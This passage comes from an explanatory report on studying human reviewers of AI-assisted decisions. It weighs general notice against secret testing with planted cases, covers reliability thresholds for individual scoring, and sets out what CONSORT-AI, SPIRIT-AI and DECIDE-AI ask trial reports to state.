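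With general notice, reviewers know that the agency always checks some decisions and plants some cases, but not which ones or when. The radiologists who read the hidden mammograms had agreed to a study on similar terms, and the airport's screeners also knew about the monitoring. General notice may make reviewers slightly more careful than they would be without checks. If the checks are permanent, the extra care continues and the measured rate still reflects ordinary work.

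Testing reviewers secretly gives the cleanest measure of how they work unobserved, but it carries the greatest risks. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether he had been warned about the monitoring. EU data-protection law also generally requires employers to tell staff what personal data they collect and why. Staff who discover a secret test may lose trust in the agency and in later studies.

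General notice is the best choice for most agencies. An agency can still randomise announcements by giving everyone the general notice and telling only some reviewers about a particular check. The experiment then measures the effect of the specific announcement, which will be smaller than the effect of going from no monitoring to some. Researchers should explain the experiment to everyone afterwards.

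The agency should also say beforehand whether results can affect pay or discipline. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores with such consequences, meaning that 80 percent of the variation in scores between screeners reflects real differences. Reaching that level took 159 to 324 projected images per screener in half a year. An agency with ten reviewers and 300 planted cases a year would have only 30 cases per reviewer, far too few to judge individuals fairly, so it should use the cases to measure the office as a whole.

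### What a trial report should state

Medical journals ask researchers to follow checklists when reporting trials. Researchers using CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, are expected to report the dates of recruitment and follow-up and who was blinded, including the people who assessed outcomes. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items for trials of AI systems, such as the version of the algorithm, the expertise its users need and how its output contributed to decisions. SPIRIT-AI is the equivalent for trial protocols, and Shi and colleagues followed it.

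DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies of AI that supports clinical decisions. It is the most useful of the four checklists for human review, because it calls for researchers to report how they familiarised users with the system, how often users agreed with it, and how users' performance changed as they learned. All four are medical, and an agency running its own trial does not have to follow any of them. Even a trial that follows them can leave out much of what a reader needs to estimate the steady state.

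| What to state | Useful detail | What the checklists ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks of run-in and of measurement, and cases per reviewer | Dates, but not cases per reviewer over time |
| Prior exposure | Months each reviewer had used this system or a similar one | Expertise and training |
| What reviewers were told | The wording of notices, and when reviewers received them | Who was blinded, but not what notice of monitoring reviewers had |
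| Catch rate by week | Errors caught and errors present, with wrong overrides and correct decisions | Learning curves, in DECIDE-AI only |
| Who judged outcomes | Their employer, what they could see, and their blinding index | Who was blinded |

Weekly counts are more useful than weekly percentages, which are mostly noise when real errors are so few. With the counts, readers can combine weeks, fit their own curve, or pool the trial with others. Planted and real errors need separate rows because reviewers may find one kind much more easily than the other.
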